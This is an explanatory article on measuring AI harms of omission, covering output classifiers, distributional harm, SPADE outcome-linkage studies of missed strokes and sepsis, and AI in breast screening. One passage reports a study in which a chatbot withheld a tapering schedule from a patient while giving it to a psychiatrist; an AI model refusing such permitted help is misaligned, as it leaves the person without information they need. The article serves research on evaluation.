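# Measuring AI harms of omission that never appear in any single output

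## What is a harm of omission, and why do checks on single outputs miss it?

A harm of omission is harm a person suffers from not getting help, information or an opportunity, judged against a stated baseline. Suppose 1,000 people describe fever, aches and tiredness to a chatbot, and it tells each of them to rest at home, drink fluids and see a doctor if they feel worse. Ten of them have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days, and needed to go to a hospital that evening. The advice was fine for the other 990. Someone who reads all 1,000 answers will find nothing false or dangerous, and the ten answers given to people with sepsis look like the rest.

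A harm of commission follows from something the system said or did, such as giving a wrong dose. The distinction between commission and omission can be unclear, since "rest at home" is also something the chatbot said. The sepsis case counts as omission because those words are harmless to nearly everyone who reads them, and the ten people were hurt by not being told to go to hospital. Whether it is fair to expect the chatbot to tell them that, for a risk of one in a hundred, depends on the choice of baseline.

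Allocative harm (some papers write "allocational") is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity from a person or group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review that classifies algorithmic harms, links the term to historically marginalized groups and to areas such as housing, employment, finance and healthcare. Most allocative harms are therefore unfair harms of omission. The ten people with sepsis may have nothing else in common, but the applicants a hiring system never shortlists may share a sex or an ethnic background.

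### What an output-level classifier checks

Companies that run chatbots screen them largely with output-level classifiers, which are programs that judge from the text whether a single output or conversation is harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a typical one. It takes a written policy and the content to be judged (a user's message, a reply or a full chat), and returns a conclusion about where the content falls under the policy, along with its reasoning. The other "guard models" that *ExpGuard* (2026) surveys work in much the same way. They label prompts and responses safe or unsafe, and several also name the category of harm.

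The policies behind these labels mostly list things that a text must not contain. *AILuminate* (2025), the safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons, has categories such as violent crime, hate and weapons. According to its documentation, the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm." Under its rule for medical advice, a response passes if it is a refusal or carries a disclaimer, and a suggestion to consult a professional counts as a disclaimer. Annotators are told not to grade accuracy at all. All 1,000 answers in the sepsis case therefore pass, because each of them mentions a doctor, and 1,000 refusals to discuss fever would pass too. The rule is a reasonable minimum standard for what a chatbot may say, but it does not test whether a response tells a sick person what they need to know.

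Research on AI ethics has the same focus. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of published measures, found that 57.3% of them examine the model and 42.6% examine its output. A quarter of the measures concern allocative harm, but 87.5% of the fairness measures also examine the model or the output, while the loss happens in a person's job search or bank account.

### Instance harm and distributional harm

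*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls part of this problem distributional harm, in which outputs are harmful in aggregate, and separates it from instance harm, in which a single output or interaction is harmful by itself. A slur is an instance harm. The phrase "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender, when nothing in the prompt calls for it, may do distributional harm. An evaluator can count slurs and try to reduce their number, but the doctor example has no bad outputs to count, so the evaluator has to compare some quantity between groups.

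*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) illustrates the distinction with Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent trained to follow explicit rules. A rule against stereotypes stops Sparrow from writing that women make poor scientists, but not from rarely mentioning women when users ask about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier findings that reducing instance harms such as toxicity can make distributional harms worse, so a drop in flagged outputs is not evidence about harm across outputs as a whole.

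Distributional harm and harm of omission overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that is slightly ruder to one group causes distributional harm by commission, while a single reply that leaves out an emergency number causes instance harm by omission. The sepsis case fits neither definition well because the 1,000 answers are much alike, so examining them together reveals no pattern in the text.

Benchmarks have tended not to measure whether people actually lose resources or opportunities. Rauh and colleagues mapped 17 benchmarks for language models and classed 13 as measuring distributional harm, but none as directly measuring an unequal allocation of resources or opportunities. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still describe allocative harm as historically lacking standardized benchmarks. They name one early exception,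 a dataset called JobFair, in which language models score and rank résumés that differ in demographic details. JobFair measures a model's decisions in a test, not whether anyone gains or loses a job.

### Three levels of omission

Harms of omission differ in how much an evaluator must collect before they show at all.

Some harms of omission are visible in a single output if a checker can compare it with a reference answer. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) posed as a patient who had ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asked for a tapering schedule. Claude Opus 4.6 warned of the danger of stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription, but it withheld the schedule in all five graded replies. It supplied the schedule when the request came from a psychiatrist. Without a reference answer, a checker sees a careful, polite reply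 and misses the missing schedule.

Judging what a reply omits may require considering the person as well as the question. Child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) discussed a chatbot that answers a teenager's question about the tallest bridges in the city after the teenager has mentioned failing a test. The reply contains nothing prohibited, but it fails to address a possible suicide risk, which a reader can see only by connecting the two messages.

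Other omissions are visible only as a difference in rates across many outputs. A single list of scientists is not wrong because it includes no women, and a single rejected résumé does not prove that a screening tool passes over women. To measure that difference, an evaluator needs hundreds or thousands of outputs and has to know which group each one concerns.

The sepsis case belongs to a third level, where the omission is visible only in later events. A reviewer with a medical textbook might well approve all 1,000 answers, since rest and fluids are ordinary advice for a fever. The evidence that ten people needed something else appears only later, in an emergency department or on a death certificate. Slow harms also belong to this level. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that evaluating single sessions gives only a weak signal about delayed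 consequences, such as regret or growing reliance on the chatbot, and calls for evaluations that track later outcomes.

### The advertisement that nobody saw

In some cases the person harmed never receives an output. Global Witness, a campaigning non-profit, placed job advertisements on Facebook in six countries and checked who saw them. Men made up 91% of the audience for the mechanic vacancies, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. The Dutch human rights institute later held that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. In October 2025 the French rights watchdog ruled that the system was indirect discrimination based on sex, and Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

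A classifier checking the mechanic advertisement would label it an ordinary job notice. A woman who never saw the advertisement has no conversation to submit for review, and she probably does not know it existed. The omission is visible only in rates calculated from the delivery counts. The 91% measures exposure, not how many women would have applied or got the job.

### Why transcripts alone cannot settle the matter

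Better classifiers would not remove this limit for omissions that show only in later events, as a short argument shows.

Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two towns consult the chatbot, and the two sets of transcripts match word for word. In the first town, ten of the reassured people have sepsis. In the second, everyone has a passing virus and recovers. Any method that scores harm from the transcripts alone, whether a keyword filter, a guard model, or a panel of physicians who read the chats, will give both towns the same score. But the advice failed ten people in the first town and none in the second, so no such score can be right for both. A score of ten is wrong by ten in the second town, and a score of five is wrong by five in each. A better classifier has the same problem because its input is still identical for both towns. If a judge's scores are partly random, they may differ by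 chance, but their distribution is the same for both towns.

Real transcripts never match word for word, and sick people may describe their symptoms differently. A classifier can pick up those differences, so the argument applies only to illness that the text does not reveal. A classifier could also learn from past cases that a certain description of fever means sepsis one time in a hundred, but somebody would first have to find out which past users had sepsis, and that information comes from outside the transcripts. Even then, the classifier would estimate the same 1% risk for both towns from earlier patients' outcomes, without showing what happened to the patients in either one.

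Experimental evidence supports the weaker claim that identical words carry different risks for different readers. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from three leading models. They had another language model act as a judge and rate the advice's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, the profile lowered the rating of the same responses from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding up to five personal details to the prompt, so that the model could adapt its advice, did not fully close the gap. The exact sizes of these differences deserve some caution because the team did not formally validate the judge against human raters.

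This argument applies only to scores based on transcripts alone. Text-based checks can still catch omissions when the checker also has a reference answer, a medical history or a hospital record, and even modest context can help. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) gathered real ChatGPT histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a language model score the risk of 5,657 health conversations twice, first in isolation and then with a profile drawn from what the same user had disclosed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk in isolation became high-risk when the profile was added. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations closely and found that 56 lacked a needed referral to a professional or played down the urgency, which is a clear form of omission. The study did not observe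 health outcomes, so its method can identify advice that could have failed someone but not how many people were failed.

Sometimes an outcome does appear in the text, as when a user writes again a week later from a hospital bed, but users who died cannot report what happened to them.

### Reading the counts

The sepsis case can illustrate the few statistical terms needed to count outcomes. Suppose the same chatbot sent another 200 people to hospital, and 30 of them had sepsis.

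| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to rest | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Sent to hospital | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 40 | 1,160 | 1,200 |

The base rate is how common the condition is in the whole group, here 40 in 1,200, or 3.3%. A false negative is a person who has the condition but is treated by the system as healthy, and here there are ten. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition that the system catches, here 30 of 40, or 75%. When a condition is rare, a system can look excellent and still have poor sensitivity. Of the people the chatbot told to rest, 99% did not have sepsis, but it also told a quarter of the people with sepsis to rest. The transcripts supply only the 1,000, the 200 and their sum, so every other number in the table has to come from medical records.

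A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. It is a range calculated by a method that, if the study were repeated many times, would capture the true value in a stated share of the repeats, usually 95%. For ten cases in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the sensitivity of 75%, which was measured in only 40 people, it runs from about 59% to 87%.

A comparison group of similar people who got different advice, or none, shows what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 people with the same complaints called a nurse instead, the nurse also told them to rest, and three turned out to have sepsis. If the two groups were alike in age and health, the chatbot looks worse by seven cases per thousand. But the interval for three in 1,000 runs from about 0.1% to 0.9% and overlaps with the chatbot's, so even 1,000 people in each group are too few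 to rule out chance.

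## How does medicine count diagnoses that were missed?

Emergency doctors send people home with reassuring advice every day, and a few of those people turn out to be seriously ill. Researchers have spent about two decades working out how to count these cases. One method, a form of outcome linkage, joins the record of the first visit to the record of a later hospital stay. Its designers used hospital databases because reading medical charts one by one works poorly.

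### Why charts hide missed diagnoses

A doctor who mistakes a stroke for an inner-ear disorder writes "inner-ear disorder" in the chart, and nothing in the note marks the diagnosis as wrong. The chart often lacks the signs that would expose the mistake, because a doctor who does not suspect a stroke may never look for them. *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) points out that charts tend to lack key details in the cases where errors occurred, so a count based on charts alone will probably be too low. Chart review is also expensive and prone to hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a stroke a week later will find it easier to believe that the first doctor should have suspected one.

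Reviewers also disagree about which cases are misses. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which pairs of experienced doctors read the records of 2,064 consultations at 21 English general practices. For each new diagnosis, the doctors followed the patient's record for at least nine more months, looking for a point where the available evidence would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. Working alone, one reviewer flagged 136 consultations (6.6%) and the other flagged 106 (5.1%), but only 35 were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about seven shared cases, so the reviewers were detecting something real, but whether a consultation counted as a miss depended mostly on who read it.

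The study's overall agreement score, a kappa of 0.63 where 1 is perfect, looks respectable because it includes the many consultations in which both reviewers saw nothing wrong. Agreement on the misses did not improve with practice. It fell from 20% in the first half of the sessions to 13% in the second, though the numbers were small. The pairs then discussed every disputed case and settled on 89 misses, or 4.3% of consultations. Both reviewers rated 40 of the 89 as "possible", a category for cases with little or no documented evidence.

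The disagreement is partly about what counts as a missed diagnosis. The English reviewers asked whether a doctor could have done better with the evidence available. The US National Academy of Medicine asks only whether the patient received an accurate and timely explanation of the health problem, so a diagnosis can be an error even if no doctor could have got it right. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists five widely used definitions and finds that none has become standard, which makes error rates hard to compare across studies.

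### How SPADE works

Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) searches large sets of billing or hospital records for suspicious sequences of diagnoses, without anyone having to judge a chart. *The data of diagnostic error* (Dhaliwal and Shojania, 2018) gives the example of a patient who comes to an emergency department with dizziness, goes home with a diagnosis of positional vertigo (a harmless inner-ear problem) and returns a week later with a stroke. One such patient proves little, since a person can have vertigo and then a stroke by coincidence. If the sequence occurs much more often than chance would explain, some of the first diagnoses were probably wrong.

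An analyst first chooses a symptom-disease pair, meaning a symptom and a dangerous disease that doctors often miss when they take the symptom to be harmless. The link has to make medical sense. Dizziness and stroke qualify because a small stroke, or a transient ischemic attack (TIA, a brief blockage whose symptoms pass), can cause dizziness and little else. Without treatment, the risk of a major stroke is high for the next 30 days and tapers off by about 90 days, so a missed case tends to become apparent soon.

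The analyst can then work in either direction. A look-back study starts with people admitted with a stroke and searches their earlier visits for symptoms that appear more often than expected. It suits a little-understood disease because it can show which symptoms doctors are misreading. A look-forward study starts with people sent home with dizziness and follows them for later strokes, to measure a dizzy patient's risk of stroke. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend doing both, since a real link should appear in both.

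In both directions, the analyst compares the observed number of events with the number expected from the background rate. Suppose 10,000 dizzy patients go home and 30 have a stroke within a month, when 10 would be expected among similar people. The observed-to-expected ratio is 3, and the excess is 20 strokes. The analyst cannot tell from this calculation which 20 of the 30 patients had a missed diagnosis.

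Timing provides another check. If the first diagnosis was wrong, a graph of later strokes by day should show a hump soon after the visit, then fall back to the background rate. If the two events are unrelated, the graph should be roughly flat.

A hump could also mean that people who visit emergency departments are in poor health that week, so SPADE needs negative controls, which are symptoms or diseases that should show no link. Liberman and Newman-Toker describe a look-forward study of roughly 30,000 patients sent home with supposedly benign dizziness. Stroke admissions rose soon after discharge, while heart attack admissions stayed at their usual level. General ill health should have raised both. A positive control is a related symptom or disease that should show a link. In a look-back study of stroke, headache can serve as one, because strokes can cause headaches too.

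### The missed-stroke study

Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) carried out the best-known look-back study, *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, four years before the method was named. They began with 198,819 admissions for stroke or TIA in nine US states in 2009 and kept the 187,188 with usable records. For each patient, they searched the previous 30 days for an emergency visit that ended with the patient going home.

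The study found such a visit in 28,248 cases (15.1% of admissions). In 4,439 of these, the doctor had already diagnosed cerebrovascular disease, the group of conditions that includes stroke, so the study does not count them as missed. The other 23,809 patients (12.7% of admissions) had gone home with a different diagnosis, and the study calls them potential misses. They include 2,243 patients (1.2% of admissions) who had gone home with a diagnosis of headache or dizziness, whom the study calls probable misses.

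The 12.7% probably includes many visits at which no stroke was missed. Many of the patients had gone home with diagnoses of bruises, sprains or urinary infections, which are unlikely to have been misdiagnosed strokes. The figure also appears to include 1,339 visits at which the doctor diagnosed a TIA, since the study subtracted only the visits coded as acute cerebrovascular disease. Care may have gone wrong in those cases, but the doctor had recognized a problem with the brain's blood supply.

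Newman-Toker and colleagues tested whether headache and dizziness were connected to the later strokes by comparing the visits before a stroke with emergency visits in general. They used back and abdominal pain as negative controls.

| Diagnosis at the earlier visit | Share of visits before a stroke | Share of all visits ending in discharge | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 3.67% | 1.53% | 2.40 |
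| Headache | 5.13% | 2.65% | 1.94 |
| Back problems | 2.40% | 3.06% | 0.78 |
| Abdominal pain | 2.29% | 4.43% | 0.52 |

The shares have to add up to 100%, so when some diagnoses are over-represented, the shares of others must fall. Patients who already had a cerebrovascular diagnosis account for 15.7% of the visits before a stroke but only 0.1% of ordinary visits, which pushes every other share down. A ratio below one for back pain therefore does not mean that back pain protects against stroke.

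The table also roughly shows how many probable misses could be coincidence. There were 2,486 headache and dizziness visits before a stroke, including repeat visits by the same patient. If these diagnoses had made up only their usual share, there would have been about 1,200. By this estimate, around half of the visits are excess and the rest could have happened anyway.

The timing suggests that coincidence explains fewer of them than that. Most of the headache and dizziness visits fell in the last few days before the stroke admission, whereas visits for back and abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month. A harmless headache is no more likely two days before a stroke than 20 days before. The pattern also fits the known course of the disease, since about three-quarters of the 30-day risk of major stroke after a TIA or minor stroke falls in the first week. Visits for the remaining diagnoses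 also clustered, so they probably included some real misses.

The type of stroke also matched the earlier symptom. Of the patients first sent home with a headache, 173 turned out to have bleeding around the brain, which typically causes a severe headache. Only seven of those first sent home with dizziness had this kind of bleeding.

### Why the estimate runs from 15,000 to 165,000

Newman-Toker and colleagues multiplied a figure of 1.3 million strokes and TIAs a year in the United States by their two rates, 1.2% and 12.7%, to get about 15,000 and 165,000 missed events a year. Both estimates depend on rates measured among admitted patients in nine states holding for the whole country.

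The elevenfold range comes from using two definitions of a miss. It is not a confidence interval, so a study with ten times as many patients would leave it just as wide. It would narrow only if someone could work out which of the 21,566 patients with other diagnoses had shown signs of stroke at the earlier visit.

Even the higher figure leaves out patients who were sent home with a missed stroke and then died before reaching a hospital, recovered without being admitted, or had a major stroke on day 31.

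### Who was missed more often

Age made a larger difference than any other patient characteristic. Of stroke patients aged 18 to 44, 3.98% had a probable miss in the previous month, compared with 0.59% of those aged 75 or over. After adjustment for other factors, men had 25% lower odds of a probable miss than women. The odds were 18% higher for Black patients, 29% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 30% higher for Hispanic patients than for non-Hispanic white patients. For an event this rare, odds are nearly the same as risk.

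Doctors may discount stroke in young people because it is uncommon at that age. Newman-Toker and colleagues accept that this can be sound reasoning, but note that bedside rules for detecting stroke in dizzy patients work at any age. They suggest that strokes in women more often cause unusual symptoms. They also note that women have more headaches and dizziness from harmless causes, which complicates the comparison with men. More visits for these harmless symptoms will fall in the month before a stroke by coincidence, and the study would count them as probable misses. The causes of the racial differences are unclear, though some earlier evidence suggests that Hispanic patients receive less thorough examinations for stroke.

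The odds of a probable miss were also about six times as high on days when an emergency department admitted the smallest share of its patients as on days when it admitted the largest share. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since only a patient who goes home can be counted as a miss.

### The risk for a dizzy patient

A look-back study measures what share of strokes followed a suspicious visit, but not the risk of stroke after a dizzy patient is sent home. Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, measured that risk at 13 medical centers of Kaiser Permanente, a US health system that also insures its patients. Of 77,315 adults sent home after an emergency visit for dizziness, 94 (0.12%) were hospitalized with a stroke within 30 days. Of those 94, 33 died or left the hospital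 for another care facility. The study treats discharge to a care facility as a sign of disability.

The result is compatible with the earlier study because dizziness is so common that a very small risk per patient can still add up to a noticeable share of all strokes. But Kerber and colleagues also looked at brain scans, which billing records do not contain, and found that more than half of the later strokes were in the front of the brain, while strokes that cause dizziness are mostly at the back. They conclude that only some of the 94 strokes were related to the original dizziness, so the true rate of missed strokes is lower than 0.12%.

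This is a good reason not to read the raw rate as a count of errors. SPADE would count only the excess over the expected number, so it already allows for some coincidence. The scans also do not show whether each case was an error, because the study included people with unsteady walking and lightheadedness, which strokes elsewhere in the brain might cause.

By counting stroke admissions, SPADE captures only the misses that went badly. Fewer than one in five people with a TIA or minor stroke have a major stroke within 90 days, so Liberman and Newman-Toker infer that for every harmful miss of this kind there are at least five diagnostic errors in total.

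### Sepsis in both directions

A pair of studies at Kaiser Permanente's Mid-Atlantic branch applied the method to sepsis, a harder case because its early symptoms vary so much. *Antecedent treat-and-release diagnoses prior to sepsis hospitalization among adult emergency department patients* (Nassery, Horberg and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,468 sepsis admissions between 2013 and 2018 and found 766 emergency visits in the preceding month that had ended with the patient going home. Two diagnoses stood out: disorders of fluids and body salts, at 2.66 times the expected frequency, and altered mental status, such as confusion, at 2.82 times. Visits with either diagnosis clustered shortly before the admission. About 2% of the sepsis admissions followed such a visit.

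In *Rate of sepsis hospitalizations after misdiagnosis in adult emergency department patients*, Horberg, Nassery and colleagues then tracked what happened after 4,549 visits with those two diagnoses. Within 30 days, 26 visits were followed by a sepsis admission, a rate of 0.57% against an expected 0.13%. The difference of 0.44 percentage points is about 20 extra admissions. Sepsis admissions spiked in the first week, while patients who had come in with bruises and other superficial injuries had fewer sepsis admissions and no spike.

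With only 26 events, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.4% to 0.8%, still well above the expected rate, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Frailty is harder to exclude. The patients who developed sepsis were older and had more medical problems, and people with bruises are a healthier comparison group than people who arrive confused and dehydrated. The first-week spike is some evidence against frailty, which alone should raise the risk throughout the month, but someone who arrives confused and dehydrated could also catch a new infection within days. The two studies used the same health system and the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a repeat elsewhere would be.

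Another way to deal with frailty is to compare each patient with themselves at another time, so that lasting differences in health between people cannot create a false signal. *Evaluating Potential Missed Opportunities to Prevent, Treat, or Diagnose Sepsis* (2025) uses this case-crossover design on US insurance claims from 2016 to 2019.

### Electronic triggers and chart review

To find individual errors, hospitals more often use electronic triggers, which are rules that search health records for a warning pattern, such as an unplanned return to the emergency department followed by admission. Clinicians then read the flagged charts and decide whether anyone missed a diagnosis. Khan and colleagues call this combination of automatic detection and structured chart review the prevailing approach, and say that no single method is perfect.

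The share of flagged charts that contain a real diagnostic error varies widely. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (2024), reviewers confirmed a missed diagnostic opportunity in 39 of 82 charts flagged by a dizziness trigger (48%) and 31 of 104 flagged by an abdominal pain trigger (30%). In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, Mahajan, Singh and colleagues confirmed errors in only 76 of 2,937 flagged records (2.6%). At that rate, a hospital pays clinicians to read almost 40 charts for each error they find.

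Software can remove many of the false alarms. The machine-learning study trained a program on the reviewers' verdicts, and for dizziness it recognized 36 of the 39 real misses and wrongly kept three of the 43 false alarms. The share of correct flags rose from 48% to 92%. The sample is small, and a program trained on the reviewers' verdicts will miss whatever they tend to overlook.

Triggers and SPADE can begin from the same events but serve different purposes. A trigger leads to a particular patient and an account of what went wrong, which a hospital needs to retrain staff or change a procedure. SPADE gives a rate for a whole population without depending on anyone's interpretation of a chart. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* correctly objects that such a rate is difficult to trace back to individuals, and Liberman and Newman-Toker present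 SPADE as a way to set priorities and track progress, not to give feedback to individual doctors. The methods can also be combined. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes using symptom-disease pairs to remove flagged cases before review if the first symptom could not plausibly have come from the later disease.

### How much data the method needs

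Missed diagnoses that end in serious harm are rare, so studies of them have to be large. Liberman and Newman-Toker advise having at least 50 to 100 outcome events, such as stroke admissions after a dizziness visit. Earlier studies found harm rates of about 0.2% to 2%. At those rates, a study would need 5,000 to 50,000 visits to see 100 events. At the 0.12% that Kerber and colleagues found, it would need about 83,000.

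Estimating a rate precisely requires counting many events. A count of 100 estimates the rate to within about 20%, while a count of 25 estimates it only to within about 40%. A large health system might collect enough visits in six months, but a small hospital could need five years, and a single doctor will never see enough patients. The same limit applies to any method that counts rare harms.

The records also have to include patients' visits to other hospitals. In one study of five health systems that Liberman and Newman-Toker cite, 25% of patients who returned to an emergency department went to a different system. In another, of missed bleeding around the brain, 37% of the misdiagnosed patients later went to a different hospital, perhaps because they had lost faith in the first one. A hospital that checks only its own records will therefore miss many of its errors, and may appear to make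 fewer of them as more patients leave for other hospitals.

Kerber and colleagues could measure this loss because Kaiser Permanente also receives the bills when its members are treated elsewhere. Without those bills, the study would have missed 20 of the 94 strokes, including 11 of the 33 that ended in death or disability. A search of the national death register added four more people who had died of a stroke without a recorded stroke admission.

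Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that a hospital with incomplete follow-up can still track its own error rate over time, since the undercount should not hide a trend. This holds only if the share of patients who go elsewhere stays about the same.

### Objections and the evidence since 2024

Billing codes are the weakest part of the data. A clerk can enter the wrong code, and a hospital that knows it is being measured can change how it codes. Liberman and Newman-Toker acknowledge both problems. Reviewers checked 398 emergency records that a trigger based on symptom-disease pairs had flagged as possible missed strokes. They found a real missed opportunity in 124 (31%) and a coding error in 162 (41%). Random coding errors should affect the control symptoms as well, so comparing observed with expected removes some of their effect. The comparison does not correct errors that favor one pair, for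 instance when a clerk records an old stroke as a new one and patients with old strokes are often dizzy.

An analyst who tests enough symptom-disease pairs in a large database will also find some that are linked only by chance. Analysts using SPADE guard against this by requiring a medical reason for the link, testing it in both directions with controls, and repeating the analysis on other data. The link between dizziness and stroke does well on these tests, and chart reviews, surveys and studies that followed patients over time also support it. Newer pairs have less evidence to support them.

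The designers concede that their method is limited for slow diseases. Diabetes and high blood pressure do their damage over years, so missed cases produce no early hump. Cancer and tuberculosis fall in between, so an analyst may have to look for a gradual rise in doctor visits and tests over the months before the diagnosis. Cancer screening has its own measure, the interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a negative test and before the next one is due.

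The most serious objection to SPADE is that nobody has checked it against a gold standard, an independent and trustworthy record of which patients doctors misdiagnosed. Liberman and Newman-Toker reply that chart review, the obvious candidate, is too unreliable. They suggest using video recordings of consultations instead, or data from a randomized trial that examines dizzy patients with eye-tracking equipment. Their reply is a fair reason not to rely on charts, but SPADE still needs to be checked against another source.

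Recent work has mostly made SPADE easier to use. *Computable phenotype for diagnostic error* (Hassoon, Ng and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard specification of the data SPADE needs and tests it in four case studies at three health systems. It shows that hospitals and insurers already hold the necessary fields, but it does not show that the cases found this way are real misses, and it calls for further validation. In December 2025, according to IHA's *New AHRQ SPADE Python Tool for diagnostic excellence*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released standalone software for the method. The software looks back 7 or 30 days from a heart attack or stroke for an earlier visit. Johns Hopkins warns in its description that in many cases the earlier visit may have been for something unrelated.

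Liberman and Newman-Toker think the most convincing test would be to see whether better diagnosis shrinks the early excess of strokes after discharge. If a hospital trains its doctors to recognize strokes in dizzy patients and the excess then shrinks, it must have consisted at least partly of missed diagnoses that better care could prevent. Better care could have such an effect, since urgent treatment after a TIA or minor stroke can cut the risk of an early second stroke by as much as 80%, according to research that Newman-Toker and colleagues cite. But a hospital could also shrink the excess by admitting every dizzy patient or changing its discharge codes, so the analyst would have to track admissions and the total number of strokes among everyone who arrived dizzy, including those admitted.

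## What has linking medical AI to later outcomes shown?

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on what medical AI misses, because screening programs can later find out which women with normal results had cancer. A woman with a normal mammogram (a breast X-ray) goes home without further tests. If a doctor diagnoses her with breast cancer a year later, the case enters a cancer registry, which the program can match against its list of normal results. A matched cancer diagnosed before the next screening is called an interval cancer. This method resembles a look-forward SPADE study, but screening is scheduled, so researchers know in advance how long to follow each woman.

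### Missed, or not yet visible?

An interval cancer does not always mean that a radiologist made a mistake. Some tumors grow from nothing visible to a noticeable lump between two screenings, and dense breast tissue hides others. Experts re-examine the earlier mammogram to find the tumors that a radiologist could have seen. Hindsight bias is as much of a problem here as in chart review.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reduced this bias by not telling radiologists where the tumors had appeared. The team used registry data to identify 268 interval cancers among 151,233 women who took part in a Swiss screening program between 2010 and 2019. Three experienced radiologists then read the earlier mammograms. The team mixed in 90 mammograms from women without cancer so the radiologists could not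 assume there was always something to find. The radiologists discussed suspicious images together and decided whether they would have ordered more tests.

The analysis covers the 119 mammograms that an AI system could also process. The three radiologists would have investigated 37 of them (31%), which the study calls potentially missed. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 23% to 40%. The radiologists found nothing worth pursuing in the other 82, but the two groups are not sharply separated, because in 42 of the 82 at least one radiologist had given a rating high enough to call for a discussion. European guidelines use four finer categories, but sorting cases into them requires the images taken at diagnosis, which the team did not have.

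The "missed" cases also include women whose mammograms had already raised suspicion. In 23 of the 37 cases, radiologists had discussed the woman's mammogram at the original screening, and in 15 they had investigated further, sometimes with a biopsy, without finding cancer. Software that points to suspicious areas may not help much in such cases.

The AI system gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 51% of the potentially missed cancers and to 13.4% of the other interval cancers. Subelack and colleagues conclude that it can detect risk in some images where radiologists saw nothing. This is doubtful, because they also report that 13.4% of women without cancer scored 50 or more. At that threshold, the AI was no more likely to flag tumors that radiologists could not see than to flag a healthy breast.

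### Running AI on old mammograms

In a much larger Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI system on 1,017,208 screening examinations from 2004 to 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at these screenings, and another 1,812 appeared later as interval cancers. The number of these cancers the AI catches depends on how many examinations it flags.

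| Share of examinations flagged | Cancers found at screening that the AI flags | Interval cancers that the AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% |
| 2% | 76.1% | 14.6% |
| 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% |

Flagging 3% of examinations at random would catch about 3% of the interval cancers, so the AI's 19% is well above chance. But the AI is far better at recognizing cancers that radiologists had already found, and testing it only on those would reveal little about whether it can prevent misses. An AI can also improve on those cancers without improving on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two releases of another product and found that the newer one gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about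 45%.

AI can also create omissions. Suppose the Norwegian program had let the AI clear the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores without a radiologist reading them. The AI would have dismissed 107 cancers that radiologists found, and sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. A program short of radiologists might accept that in return for reading 70% fewer examinations.

These estimates are hypothetical, because the radiologists had not seen the AI's scores and nobody knows how they would have responded. At the 1% setting, the AI flagged 147 interval cancers. Radiologists had already selected 51 of these for discussion and had called 21 of the women back for tests that came out negative, so an extra flag might have made no difference in those cases.

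An AI can also give an examination a high score without locating the tumor. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 25% of the 336 interval cancers, but only 58% of those flags were on the precise lesion. A flag elsewhere might still lead to tests that reveal the tumor, or it might draw the radiologist's attention to the wrong spot.

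Old images may also differ from new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the software silently at 12 London sites in 2023, using a threshold based on data from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11% to 12% of women for further tests, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human reader, so the team had to reset the threshold.

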